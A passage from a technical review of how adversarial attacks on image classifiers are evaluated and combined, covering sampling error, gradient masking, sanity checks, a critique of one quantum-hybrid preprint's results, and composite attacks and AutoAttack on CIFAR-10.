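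Dong and colleagues apply the threshold by replacing any adversarial example whose change exceeds it with the clean image. If the closest adversarial example the attack finds is at distance 1.05 and the threshold is 1.0, an initially correct image still counts as correct. But an adversarial example might exist at 0.98, and a fixed-budget attack, which doesn't minimize the change, might have found it. A high value of the confidence parameter κ lengthens every change, so the threshold rejects the adversarial examples for some images that the attack could have broken within the budget with κ = 0.

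### Accuracy at many budgets

Testing at a single ε can give the wrong impression of which model, or which attack, is stronger, because the ranking can change with ε. Dong and colleagues compared the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues with one trained by another method, TRADES. Under the basic iterative method with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, the TRADES model had the higher accuracy, 56.8% against 48.3%. It was also more accurate at ε = 0.05, but less accurate at ε = 0.15.

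Dong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against ε and against the number of steps or queries. For a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, they search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε would also succeed at any larger one, which is true of a perfect attack but not always of PGD.

A curve of accuracy against ε is also useful for evaluating combined attacks because it includes budgets at which a combination can improve on a single attack. If PGD alone already reduces accuracy to 0%, no combination can do better, and a study that tests only that budget will show no benefit from combining attacks. At a very small ε, hardly any image has an adversarial example within the budget, so all the attacks will again give similar accuracies.

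### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. If the accuracy is p and there are n images, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far on each side, from roughly 47% to 53%. The standard error is 5 points with 100 images, the number Pintor and colleagues used, and 0.5 points with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Recent work often uses about 1,000 images. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports attacks on 1,024 images per model.

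Repeating an attack doesn't reduce this error. Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran every attack five times and averaged the results. Averaging smooths out randomness in the attack, such as PGD's starting points, but if every run used the same images, the result still depends on which images were chosen.

### Why small gaps need a paired test

Suppose attack A leaves a model with 50% accuracy on 1,000 images and attack B leaves it with 48.5% on the same images. Because the images are the same, most of the sampling error is common to both accuracies and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If each attack had used its own random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

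McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. Suppose B breaks 20 images that A doesn't, and A breaks 5 that B doesn't. If the attacks were equally strong, each of those 25 images would be equally likely to be broken by either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. B is therefore very probably stronger on images of this kind. If the same gap of 15 images came from a split of 215 to 200, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. Both splits can produce the same pair of accuracies, so readers can't tell which one occurred if a paper reports only accuracies.

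The union of attacks A and B breaks every image that A breaks, so testing whether it beats A is pointless, but an evaluator can estimate how much B adds. If, out of 1,000 images, B breaks 20 that A doesn't, the gain is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluator can then use McNemar's test to compare the union of A and B with the union of two runs of A.

Carlini and colleagues also ask for per-image results, so that evaluators can report accuracy under the union of all the attacks they run. They add that, in practice, the strongest single attack often gives very nearly the same accuracy. If that is typical, most gains from combining attacks will be small, and studies will need large samples and paired tests to detect them.

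### Gradient masking

Sampling error is usually a much smaller problem than an attack that doesn't work. Attacks most often fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples even though the examples exist. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all follow gradients, so masking can make all three fail at once, in which case their combination fails too.

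In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can cause masking. It may include an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may process the input at random, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. Using attacks designed to get around the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For operations without a usable derivative, for example, they ran the real operation on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

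Masking can also arise by accident, from the arithmetic of the cross-entropy loss. In a two-class model, let s be the correct class's logit minus the other logit, and let p_y be the probability the model gives the correct class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s is −(1 − p_y). Its size is 0.018 at s = 4 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at s = 100, which is near the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can represent. When s is slightly larger, the computer rounds the derivative to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't move the image and PGD stays wherever it started. The margin loss avoids this problem because it equals −s, so its derivative is −1 however confident the model is.

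*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in undefended classifiers trained on voting data. Two models gave zero gradients. On a third model, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size didn't grow steadily stronger as ε increased.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation of defensive distillation, an early defence, and got an accuracy of 95% under attack. When they made the attack use the logits instead of the softmax outputs, accuracy fell to 1%. On a model like this, adding a margin-loss attack to PGD would make combining attacks look very effective, but the margin-loss attack alone would cause nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

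### Checks that expose a faulty evaluation

Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues list several checks that follow from what an attack is allowed to do.

- **PGD should do at least as well as FGSM at the same ε.** FGSM's output is one of the images PGD could reach. If FGSM breaks more images, PGD is probably stuck or has a bad step size.
- **Accuracy should not rise as ε grows.** A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.
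- **A very large ε should bring accuracy to chance or below.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must then give every image the same answer, which is right for only 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. With no limit at all, an attack should succeed every time.
- **Attacks without gradients should not win.** If random sampling or a black-box attack breaks images that PGD can't, the gradients are probably misleading.
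- **Doubling the number of steps should change little.** If accuracy keeps falling, the attack hadn't finished.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues passes the first check. Many published results don't, including some for digit classifiers in studies that pair these attacks. Zarras reports that FGSM cut a fully connected network's accuracy on MNIST by 68 points, PGD by 33 and Carlini-Wagner by 11. If FGSM and PGD had the same ε, PGD's smaller drop is a warning sign. The Carlini-Wagner figure is suspicious at any setting, because DeepFool, which also looks for a minimal change, cut the same network's accuracy by 91 points. Zarras attributes the differences mainly to the networks' architectures, but acknowledges that the attack settings were fixed rather than tuned for each model.

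*Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024) reports a stranger result. Accuracy on MNIST was 10% under FGSM, 1.35% under PGD and 97.7% under Carlini-Wagner. The paper's measure of image quality implies that the Carlini-Wagner images had about eight times the mean squared error of the FGSM images. Carlini-Wagner is designed to find small changes, but here it apparently made large ones and still rarely fooled the classifier. A mistake in the code seems a better explanation than a robust model, though the paper doesn't comment on the result.

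Researchers sometimes dispute that a failed check matters, as the developers of a defence called Sabre did in a response included in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of their work. They said that iterative attacks would outperform single-step ones only if the iterative attacks changed just the images that the model classified correctly. But if further steps return misclassified images to the correct class, the evaluator should stop the attack at its first success. Continuing past that point is a flaw in the evaluation and gives no reason to trust the higher accuracy.

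Passing the checks doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, and Carlini and colleagues call their own list neither necessary nor sufficient. Philippon and Gagné found that accuracy fell to about 0% at ε = 0.08 and concluded that masking had little or no effect on their models. That result rules out a complete failure of the attack, but it can't show that the attack found most of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.031, the budget they used for their main results.

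Pintor and colleagues automated some of the checks. Their software flags an evaluation if, for example, the gradient is zero, the loss jumps about under tiny random changes, the loss is still falling in the last ten steps, or an attack fails even with no limit on the size of its changes. They tested it on defences whose original evaluations other researchers had already discredited. Fixing the flagged faults lowered one defence's accuracy from 67% to 9% and another's from 77% to 1%, drops far too large to be explained by sampling error, even with 100 images. The software raised no flags on two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound. It flagged all six of the more recent defences they tried, because unlimited attacks failed on some images. The published accuracies of those six may therefore be too high, but the flags don't show by how much.

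### What guidance from 2025 and 2026 adds

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* still cites the 2019 checklist for three requirements: diverse attacks, evidence that they have converged, and adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. The last is the hardest to satisfy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Many evaluators now run AutoAttack, a standard suite that needs no tuning but isn't adapted to any particular defence.

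Newer work mostly tries to test the attacks themselves before anyone relies on them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* presents AttackBench, which runs different implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result.

*Auto-ART* (2026) adds a screening stage that looks for gradient masking before the main attacks run. It uses three signals, including a discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. The paper reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flagged did have masking. This suggests that few of its warnings are false, but it doesn't show how many masked models the screen misses.

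*Auto-ART* also recommends testing under several norms, and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points in worst-case accuracy that single-norm results did not show. A study of combined attacks can do this by reporting accuracy separately for each norm before pooling the results.

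## What did studies that paired these three attacks find?

Few studies report accuracy under pairs of these attacks. The most complete results are in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Strategies*, a December 2024 preprint by Yocam, Rizi and colleagues. It is mostly a survey of ways to protect quantum machine learning, but it includes an experiment with all three pairs. Accuracy fell sharply, though the reported numbers are hard to reconcile with one another.

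### The experiment

Yocam and colleagues attacked a hybrid classifier, which joins an ordinary convolutional network to a small quantum circuit. The circuit rotates each qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, by an angle learned in training, then links neighbouring qubits. The model combines the circuit's output with the convolutional network's prediction. The whole model ran in simulation on conventional hardware. The study gives no result for the convolutional network alone, so we can't tell whether the quantum part made any difference.

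The images came from MNIST and from the "Digits" part of EMNIST, a larger collection of handwriting in the same format. For each pair of attacks, Yocam and colleagues trained a model and measured its accuracy before and after the attacks. They then repeated the test with adversarial training. They call the attacks "white-box, targeted, compounded".

| Dataset and pair | Clean accuracy | Clean loss | Post-attack accuracy | Post-attack loss | Post-attack accuracy after adversarial training |
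|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM + CW | 100% | 0.0006 | 16% | 3.93 | 100% |
| MNIST, FGSM + PGD | 100% | 0.0029 | 5% | 7.88 | 100% |
| MNIST, CW + PGD | 100% | 0.0028 | 92% | 0.13 | 100% |
| EMNIST, FGSM + CW | 100% | 0.0016 | 12% | 4.33 | 100% |
| EMNIST, FGSM + PGD | 100% | 0.0006 | 25% | 3.07 | 100% |
| EMNIST, CW + PGD | 98% | 0.0416 | 77% | 0.48 | 100% |

Every pair that included FGSM cut accuracy to 25% or less, while CW + PGD left most images correctly classified. Yocam and colleagues conclude that FGSM is the most potent of the three attacks, so adding either of the others to it has a large effect. They attribute the weak result for CW + PGD to how small its changes are.

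On MNIST, FGSM + PGD produced the lowest accuracy in the table and the highest loss. The paper nevertheless states that this pair has no significant impact because PGD already includes the principle of FGSM. That explanation is reasonable in theory, but it doesn't fit the MNIST results.

### Was FGSM the strongest attack?

Yocam and colleagues don't report running each attack alone, so their table can't show how much Carlini-Wagner added to FGSM. FGSM alone might have left the first MNIST model at 16% accuracy, in which case Carlini-Wagner added nothing, or at 60%, in which case it added a great deal.

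The losses do suggest that FGSM did much of the damage. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 stops at the boundary between two classes. If only two classes are in contention, the correct one then has a probability of about 0.5, which is a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Had Carlini-Wagner caused all the errors in the FGSM + CW rows, the average loss would have been about 0.7 at most. It was 3.93 and 4.33, so many images must have ended up far past the boundary. FGSM can easily leave them there, because it takes its full step even where a shorter one would do. (Carlini-Wagner with a large κ could too, but the preprint doesn't give κ.)

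Most of the evidence suggests that PGD is a stronger algorithm than FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues note that FGSM usually succeeds less often than more complex methods. On ImageNet, FGSM produced an error rate of 63% to 69%, while an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class fooled the model more than 99% of the time. *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection* reports that deep-learning models suffered most under PGD. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* describes PGD as the benchmark attack because of its strength.

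With equal budgets, PGD should therefore have done at least as well as FGSM. The most likely explanation for the CW + PGD rows is that the settings weakened PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Yocam and colleagues used the Torchattacks library, in which the user sets ε, the step size and the number of steps separately for each attack, and they report none of these values.

This could easily happen with settings like those in Kim's description of the library, where one example runs PGD for seven steps of 2/255. Suppose an experimenter raised ε to 0.3 for both attacks, a common limit for MNIST, but didn't change the number or size of the steps. FGSM would move every pixel by up to 0.3, while PGD could move a pixel at most 14/255, or 0.055, from its random starting point.

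Carlini-Wagner could be weak on digits for a different reason. Kim's example runs it for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and the Adam optimiser moves each variable by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the variable w behind each pixel can change by about 1 in total. The pixel's value v is ½(tanh(w) + 1), which equals 1/(1 + e⁻²ʷ), so raising w by 1 multiplies the pixel's odds, v/(1 − v), by about 7.4. That can raise a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.88, but a nearly black one only from 0.001 to 0.007. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the attack could change little except the grey edges of the strokes. The same settings would do better on photographs, which have many more mid-tones.

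Both explanations are guesses about settings that nobody outside the project can check. Still, something must have gone wrong with Carlini-Wagner. Without a budget, it should make the classifier mislabel nearly every image, yet the CW + PGD pair left 92% correct on MNIST. That is strange whether the pair was a union or a chain that ended with Carlini-Wagner. If the chain ended with PGD, that step could have undone Carlini-Wagner's successes, but then the figure is a poor measure of the attacks' combined strength. FGSM also lowered the accuracy of Zarras's fully connected network more than the other two attacks did.

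### The MNIST results can't be unions on one model

The preprint doesn't make clear whether each pair was a chain or a union. Yocam and colleagues describe FGSM + CW as finding an initial perturbation with FGSM and refining it with Carlini-Wagner, which is a chain. But they may have used Torchattacks' MultiAttack, which appears to compute a union.

The bounds on unions give a partial test of whether all three MNIST rows are unions on the same model, built from the same three sets of attack outputs.

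1. CW + PGD left 92% of images correct, so together the two attacks broke 8%. PGD alone therefore broke at most 8%.
2. FGSM + PGD left 5% correct, so together they broke 95%. PGD accounts for at most 8 points of that, so FGSM alone broke at least 87%.
3. FGSM + CW left 16% correct, so together they broke 84%. FGSM alone therefore broke at most 84%.

FGSM would have to break at least 87% of the images and at most 84% of them, which is impossible, so the supposition is false. Even if rounding put each published accuracy off by half a point in the most helpful direction, FGSM would still have to break at least 86% and at most 84.5%. PGD's random starts could explain some of the gap if Yocam and colleagues reran PGD for each pair, but the clean losses suggest a simpler explanation.

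Clean loss doesn't depend on the attack, so three tests of one model on the same images should give the same value. The MNIST values differ by a factor of more than four and the EMNIST values by a factor of more than seventy. One EMNIST row also has a different clean accuracy. Yocam and colleagues list model training as a step in the procedure for each test, so they probably trained a new model for every pair.

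The EMNIST accuracies would pass the union test. If they came from a single model, they would imply that FGSM alone broke between 65% and 75% of images, but the clean accuracies almost rule out a single model.

FGSM + PGD was the strongest pair on MNIST, by 11 points, and FGSM + CW was the strongest on EMNIST, by 13 points. The standard errors are below one point, so these gaps are far too large to come from the choice of test images. Each pair had its own trained model, so the gaps could come from differences between the attacks or from one model happening to be more fragile than another. Training several models per pair would separate these two causes, but the preprint gives only one result for each pair.

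### Two digits, not ten

The preprint describes the full MNIST and EMNIST datasets, and its list of model parameters describes the classifier as recognising "[0,9]". But the same list gives much smaller sample sizes, which for MNIST are 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images instead of 60,000 and 10,000.

Those totals match the counts for the digits 0 and 1. *QCNN with Rough Path Signature Kernels* (2026), another quantum machine-learning study, reports 5,923 zeros and 6,742 ones in the training set, a total of 12,665, and 980 zeros and 1,135 ones in the test set, a total of 2,115. *On Neural Quantum Support Vector Machines* (2023) gives the same two totals for the same task.

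The EMNIST sizes, 48,000 training and 8,000 test images, also match a two-digit subset. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) describes the Digits set as balanced, with 240,000 training and 40,000 test images across ten digits, so two digits account for exactly 48,000 and 8,000. All four numbers are very unlikely to match by accident, so the experiment almost certainly used two classes.

With only two classes, always answering "1" would be right for 54% of the MNIST test images, so an accuracy of 5% is much worse than guessing and means the attacked model reliably gives the opposite answer. The problem is also unusual in having a single boundary between two digits that look very different. A ten-class model has many more boundaries for an attack to find, and the ranking of the attack pairs could easily change.

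It also empties the word "targeted" of meaning. If the only classes are y and t, then p_t = 1 − p_y, and raising the probability of the target is the same thing as lowering the probability of the correct class. The gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, so targeted FGSM subtracts what untargeted FGSM adds, and both produce the same image. (If the network kept ten outputs the match would be only approximate, because it would still have eight classes that it had never seen in training.)

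Yocam and colleagues don't say how they chose the target. They may have used the other digit each time, or not used a target at all. They are very unlikely to have used one fixed digit for the whole test set, because if every attack had aimed at "1", the 1,135 images of ones would already have been in the target class, and accuracy would probably have stayed above 50%. In Torchattacks, the user has to switch on targeted attacks with a separate setting, which the preprint doesn't mention. The preprint defines a targeted attack as one in which "a classifier within the HNN model has been targeted for misclassification", where HNN stands for hybrid neural network, but the definition doesn't mention a chosen wrong class.

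"Compounded" has a similar problem, because the preprint uses it in two senses. Yocam and colleagues define a compounded attack as one that coordinates its changes across a batch of inputs, to get past defences that examine each input by itself. Elsewhere they use the word for a combination of several attacks. Only the second sense fits the experiment, because FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner compute a change for each image separately, and pairing two of them doesn't change that. Software processes the images in batches only to save time. The results therefore don't show how well attacks coordinated across a batch work.

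### What 100% after adversarial training could mean

For adversarial training, Yocam and colleagues attacked the trained model, added the attacked images to the clean ones, and retrained the model on both. Their procedure then applies the attack again and measures accuracy. All six accuracies under attack were 100% after this training, but the significance of that result depends on whether the second attack used the retrained model's gradients.

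An attack makes each image using one particular set of weights. If an evaluator tests a retrained model on the old images, the test no longer measures white-box robustness, because those images were made with gradients from the model before retraining.

The four-pixel linear model shows how old attacked images can make a retrained model look robust when it isn't. FGSM with ε = 0.1 fooled the original model by moving the image from (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). If retraining changes the second weight and the constant so that the score becomes 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.5x₄ − 1, the clean image still scores 0.4. The old attacked image now scores 0.1, so the model classifies it correctly. But a fresh FGSM attack on the new weights moves the image to (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4) and the score to −0.1, so the retrained model is as vulnerable as the original.

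The preprint doesn't make clear which kind of test produced the 100%. The losses after retraining were between 0.001 and 0.012, about what a confident model scores on clean images. Losses that low would be remarkable against fresh white-box attacks, which had previously left accuracy at 5%, but they are possible because 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart. Including attacked versions of the test images in the retraining set could also produce such a result, and the procedure doesn't specify which images that set contained.

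Even newly generated attack images can give a false result if they come from the same one-step attack used to train the model. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM images. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but FGSM raised its accuracy to between 86.2% and 88.7%, so the attack had failed.

They call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and a single step makes a change so simple and predictable that the model can learn to recognise it and infer the label. When they trained and tested with a single step toward the class the model considered least likely, the effect disappeared. Clean accuracy was 77.3%, and accuracy under attack was between 72.0% and 73.4%.

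That remedy wouldn't work with two classes. If a model is nearly always right, its least likely class is the other digit, and a step toward it is identical to FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest replacing the correct label with the model's predicted one, but the two labels are the same for a model with 100% clean accuracy. Such a model also can't show the usual warning sign, which is higher accuracy under attack than on clean images.

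Label leaking also disappeared under iterative attacks, probably because their changes are harder to predict, so it is a plausible concern for the pairs that include FGSM but a poor explanation for the CW + PGD rows. The effect may have been small anyway, since Kurakin and colleagues found at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images when they re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST classifier.

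A larger worry is that the model learned to resist only the attack it was trained on. Kurakin and colleagues trained another ImageNet model on one-step attacks toward the least likely class. It classified 73.9% of images correctly under the same one-step attack with ε = 16/255. Under the iterative version of that attack, a similarly trained model classified only 1.5% correctly, barely more than the 0.7% for a model with no adversarial training. They also found that training at a single ε made networks robust only to that ε, so they drew a new value for each training image. They regenerated the attacked images at every training step, whereas the preprint's procedure generates one set and retrains on it.

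A convincing test of the hybrid classifier would attack the retrained weights with a long run of PGD from several random starts, then repeat the attack at larger budgets until accuracy fell. The reported 100% would also mean much more if the retrained model had held up against a pair of attacks it hadn't seen. For example, Yocam and colleagues could have tested the model trained on FGSM + CW against CW + PGD, but the preprint reports only one defended result for each pair.

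### A hybrid of FGSM and PGD

Dhanaraj and colleagues (2024) proposed a hybrid attack that computes its perturbations with both FGSM and PGD. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces).

| Dataset | Confidence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.99% | 98.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 55.4% |
| CelebA | 99.93% | 75.33% |

Neither column measures what FGSM adds to PGD. Confidence normally means the probability that a classifier assigns to its answer. If these figures are confidences in wrong answers, they measure only how high that probability was on the images where the attack succeeded. An attack that succeeded on one image in ten could still reach 99.99%, so the figures would be a poor substitute for a success rate.

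The robust accuracies come from a study of defences, and Dhanaraj and colleagues present them as better than those of earlier models. Higher robust accuracy means that the defence did better and the attack did worse. An unusually strong hybrid attack should leave lower robust accuracy than PGD alone on the same model at the same ε. The 55.4% on CIFAR-10 doesn't look unusual beside the 56.8% that the TRADES model kept under the basic iterative method, though the models and budgets may well differ.

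Pairing FGSM with PGD would probably also add little, because both follow the sign of the cross-entropy gradient. With a large enough step size, PGD's first step from the clean image is the same as FGSM. A hybrid of the two can mainly change where PGD starts. Carlini-Wagner uses a different loss function, so a pair that includes it has a better chance of fooling the classifier on images where PGD fails.

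### Later tests of quantum-classical models

*HQMSGAN* (Stanly, Selvaraj and Paul, October 2026), the newest comparable work, tests its attacks one at a time. It uses FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method and a version of that method with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. All four follow the gradient of the same loss, and Carlini-Wagner isn't among them.

Stanly and colleagues also use their quantum circuit differently. They put it in a generator, a network trained to turn an attacked image back into a clean one, and use an ordinary convolutional network as the classifier. They train the generator on clean and attacked images together, using Amazon's quantum simulators instead of real quantum hardware. This experiment can compare a quantum defence with a classical one, but it can't confirm or correct the accuracies that Yocam and colleagues reported for pairs of attacks.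 The two groups do disagree about how the attacks rank. Stanly and colleagues describe PGD, which they treat as FGSM repeated many times, as the strongest form of white-box attack.

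## Do chains and unions lower accuracy further than the best single attack?

Chains and unions usually lower accuracy further, but not by much. On defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, with every attack held to the same budget, accuracy under a good chain or union is mostly within about a percentage point of accuracy under the strongest single attack.

Mao and colleagues made the most direct comparison by testing single attacks, a union and a chain on the same models. Their method, Composite Adversarial Attacks, uses a program to select which attacks go into the chain.

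### How the search builds a chain

The six attacks in the ℓ∞ pool are FGSM, PGD, the fixed-budget version of Carlini-Wagner, PGD with momentum, SPSA and MultiTargeted. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's response to random changes in the input. MultiTargeted runs PGD against nine wrong classes in turn, each time raising Z_t − Z_y for the target class t. No stage may use an ε larger than the whole chain's budget.

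There are too many possible chains to test them all, so Mao and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random chains and scores each by how many images it makes the classifier mislabel, with a small penalty for every step. It then makes new chains by splicing two good ones or by changing an attack or a setting, and keeps the best. It makes ten new chains in each of 40 generations, so it tries only about 420 in total. Mao and colleagues ran the search on 4,000 training images and measured the winning chain on the 10,000 test images, so the search couldn't tailor the chain to the test set.

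Chaining attacks at random can lower accuracy less than running the best single attack. The best of 100 random chains left an adversarially trained model with 52.1% accuracy, while the best attack in the pool, run alone, left it with 50.1%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy after each attack for five of the seven defences that Mao and colleagues tested at ε = 8/255. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-norm attack. ODI-PGD is PGD with 20 restarts from starting points chosen to make the model's outputs vary. Neither attack was in the pool.

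| Attack | Mądry | TRADES | MMA | JEM | PCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.95% | 53.47% | 50.04% | 9.21% | 8.12% |
| FAB | 49.81% | 51.70% | 42.47% | 62.71% | 0.71% |
| ODI-PGD | 49.37% | 51.29% | 41.75% | 8.62% | 0.53% |
| Best single attack in the pool | 50.12% | 52.01% | 41.85% | 9.12% | 0.84% |
| Searched union | 49.58% | 51.51% | 41.56% | 8.33% | 0.73% |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 51.28% | 41.44% | 8.15% | 0.28% |
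| Searched chain | 49.18% | 51.19% | 40.87% | 7.47% | 0.0% |

(The first column is for a model trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. It can't have the same weights as the one that 20 steps of PGD left at 45.8%, because a longer PGD attack left this one at 51.95%.)

The searched chain made that model misclassify 94 more of the 10,000 images than the best single attack in the pool did, but only 19 more than ODI-PGD, a single attack outside the pool. Over all seven defences, the chain's lead over ODI-PGD ranged from 0.10 to 1.15 percentage points. The searched union did worse than ODI-PGD on five of the seven, but ODI-PGD used four times as many gradient evaluations.

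Some attacks counted as single are already unions of a kind, so combining them with others adds less. MultiTargeted, the pool's best single attack, succeeds if any of its nine runs does, and ODI-PGD gets 20 attempts at each image.

The chain's lead over AutoAttack on the same model was 0.07 points, or seven images. That could be chance, and Mao and colleagues don't give the per-image results needed for a paired test. But the chain left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all seven defences. Without a new search, it also left accuracy 0.19 to 0.45 points lower on six more adversarially trained models with other architectures or datasets. Its advantage is therefore probably real, though tiny.

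### How much of the gain comes from chaining?

The searched chain also pools the output of every stage, so comparing it with the searched union comes closest to isolating the effect of chaining. The union ran MultiTargeted, PGD and fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner separately, with the same number of gradient evaluations as the chain. Accuracy was 0.20 to 0.86 points lower under the chain than under the union, with a mean difference of 0.55 points.

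Even that comparison changes the attacks as well as how they are combined, since the chain has no PGD stage and runs MultiTargeted twice. A cleaner test, which Mao and colleagues don't report, would run each of the chain's three stages from the original image and pool the results.

The gains were larger on ImageNet. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained model kept 41.24% accuracy under FAB, 40.03% under AutoAttack and 38.30% under the chain found on CIFAR-10. A chain found by a new search on ImageNet lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 38.21%. On a second defence, the corresponding figures were 21.86%, 21.54%, 19.41% and 19.27%. Mao and colleagues suggest that a task with more classes and larger images gives attacks more opportunities to find different errors.

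That may be right, but the ImageNet comparison has no row for MultiTargeted alone or for a union. If MultiTargeted suits ImageNet especially well, it could account for the gain without any chaining. The sample is also small. Mao and colleagues say they used 1,000 images, but one run on 1,000 images can't produce an accuracy of 40.03%. They may have averaged several runs or used a different number of images.

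Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the chain found by the search reduced accuracy to 69.22%, compared with 69.26% for AutoAttack and 69.46% for FAB. The ℓ2 pool included a version of the original Carlini-Wagner attack, but the chain used DDN instead, a later variant that shrinks the change after each success and pushes harder toward misclassification after each failure.

### What the search chose

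The best three-stage ℓ∞ chain found was MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner for 125, all with the full ε of 8/255. The search left out one-step FGSM. When Mao and colleagues allowed five stages, FGSM appeared only as the final stage, with ε = 1/255.

Longer chains were stronger, and not only because they used more computation. The three-stage chain broke more images than MultiTargeted alone, with 800 gradient evaluations against 900.

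Chains of similar attacks gained little. Mao and colleagues found that combining PGD with momentum and ordinary PGD, which use the same loss, hardly helped. They credit the best chain's success to its variety, saying that Carlini-Wagner's margin loss helps attacks based on cross-entropy. Their appendix doesn't support this explanation, because it defines MultiTargeted with margin losses too, so the CIFAR-10 chain has no cross-entropy stage.

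The stages also differ in how they choose a target. Each MultiTargeted run aims at one fixed wrong class, while the Carlini-Wagner stage follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Because it can switch classes, the Carlini-Wagner stage might succeed on an image where every fixed-target run fails. The ImageNet search did mix losses, since its chain ended with cross-entropy PGD at 3/255.

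### Insurance against a failed attack

The strongest case for combining attacks is in the JEM and PCL columns of the table, because a different attack was stronger in each. JEM is a classifier trained as an energy-based model, and PCL is a defence that constrains the network's hidden layers. PGD cut JEM's accuracy to 9.21%, while FAB left it at 62.71%. On PCL, FAB was stronger, cutting accuracy to 0.71%, compared with 8.12% under PGD.

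FAB's accuracy on JEM differed from AutoAttack's by almost 55 points. An evaluator who relied on FAB would have had little warning of this, because its accuracies on the other six defences were within about a point of AutoAttack's.

A union of PGD and FAB would leave JEM with at most 9.21% accuracy and PCL with at most 0.71%, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know in advance which attack would fail. This benefit is much larger than the fraction of a point by which combining usually lowers accuracy when every attack works, but it only matters on the occasional model where one fails.

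### AutoAttack: a fixed union

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, builds this insurance into a standard test. It has four parts, which Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, describe and then test separately:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD, or APGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. It halves the step when the loss stops improving.
2. **Targeted APGD.** This runs APGD toward each of the likeliest wrong classes in turn and counts any error as a success. Its loss is a rescaled margin loss.
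3. **Targeted FAB.** This estimates where the nearest boundary with another class lies, moves the image there, and pulls the result back toward the original to keep the change small.
4. **Square.** This changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

The loss in targeted APGD is the difference of logits ratio:

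−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎))

Here Z₍₁₎ is the largest logit, Z₍₃₎ the third largest and Z₍₄₎ the fourth. If the logits are 10 for the correct class, 8 for the target, and 5 and 3 for the next two, the loss is −2/6, or −0.33. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is still −0.33, but the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish.

AutoAttack starts each of its attacks from the original image, or from a random point near it, and runs each one only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. It is therefore a union. Its first two attacks closely resemble the common pairing of PGD with cross-entropy and PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

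RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Melis and colleagues took three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from it, along with a fourth model whose defence relies on gradient masking. They added AutoAttack's parts one at a time on 1,000 images at ε = 8/255. These are the success rates without random starts:

| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Masked ResNet-18 |
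|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
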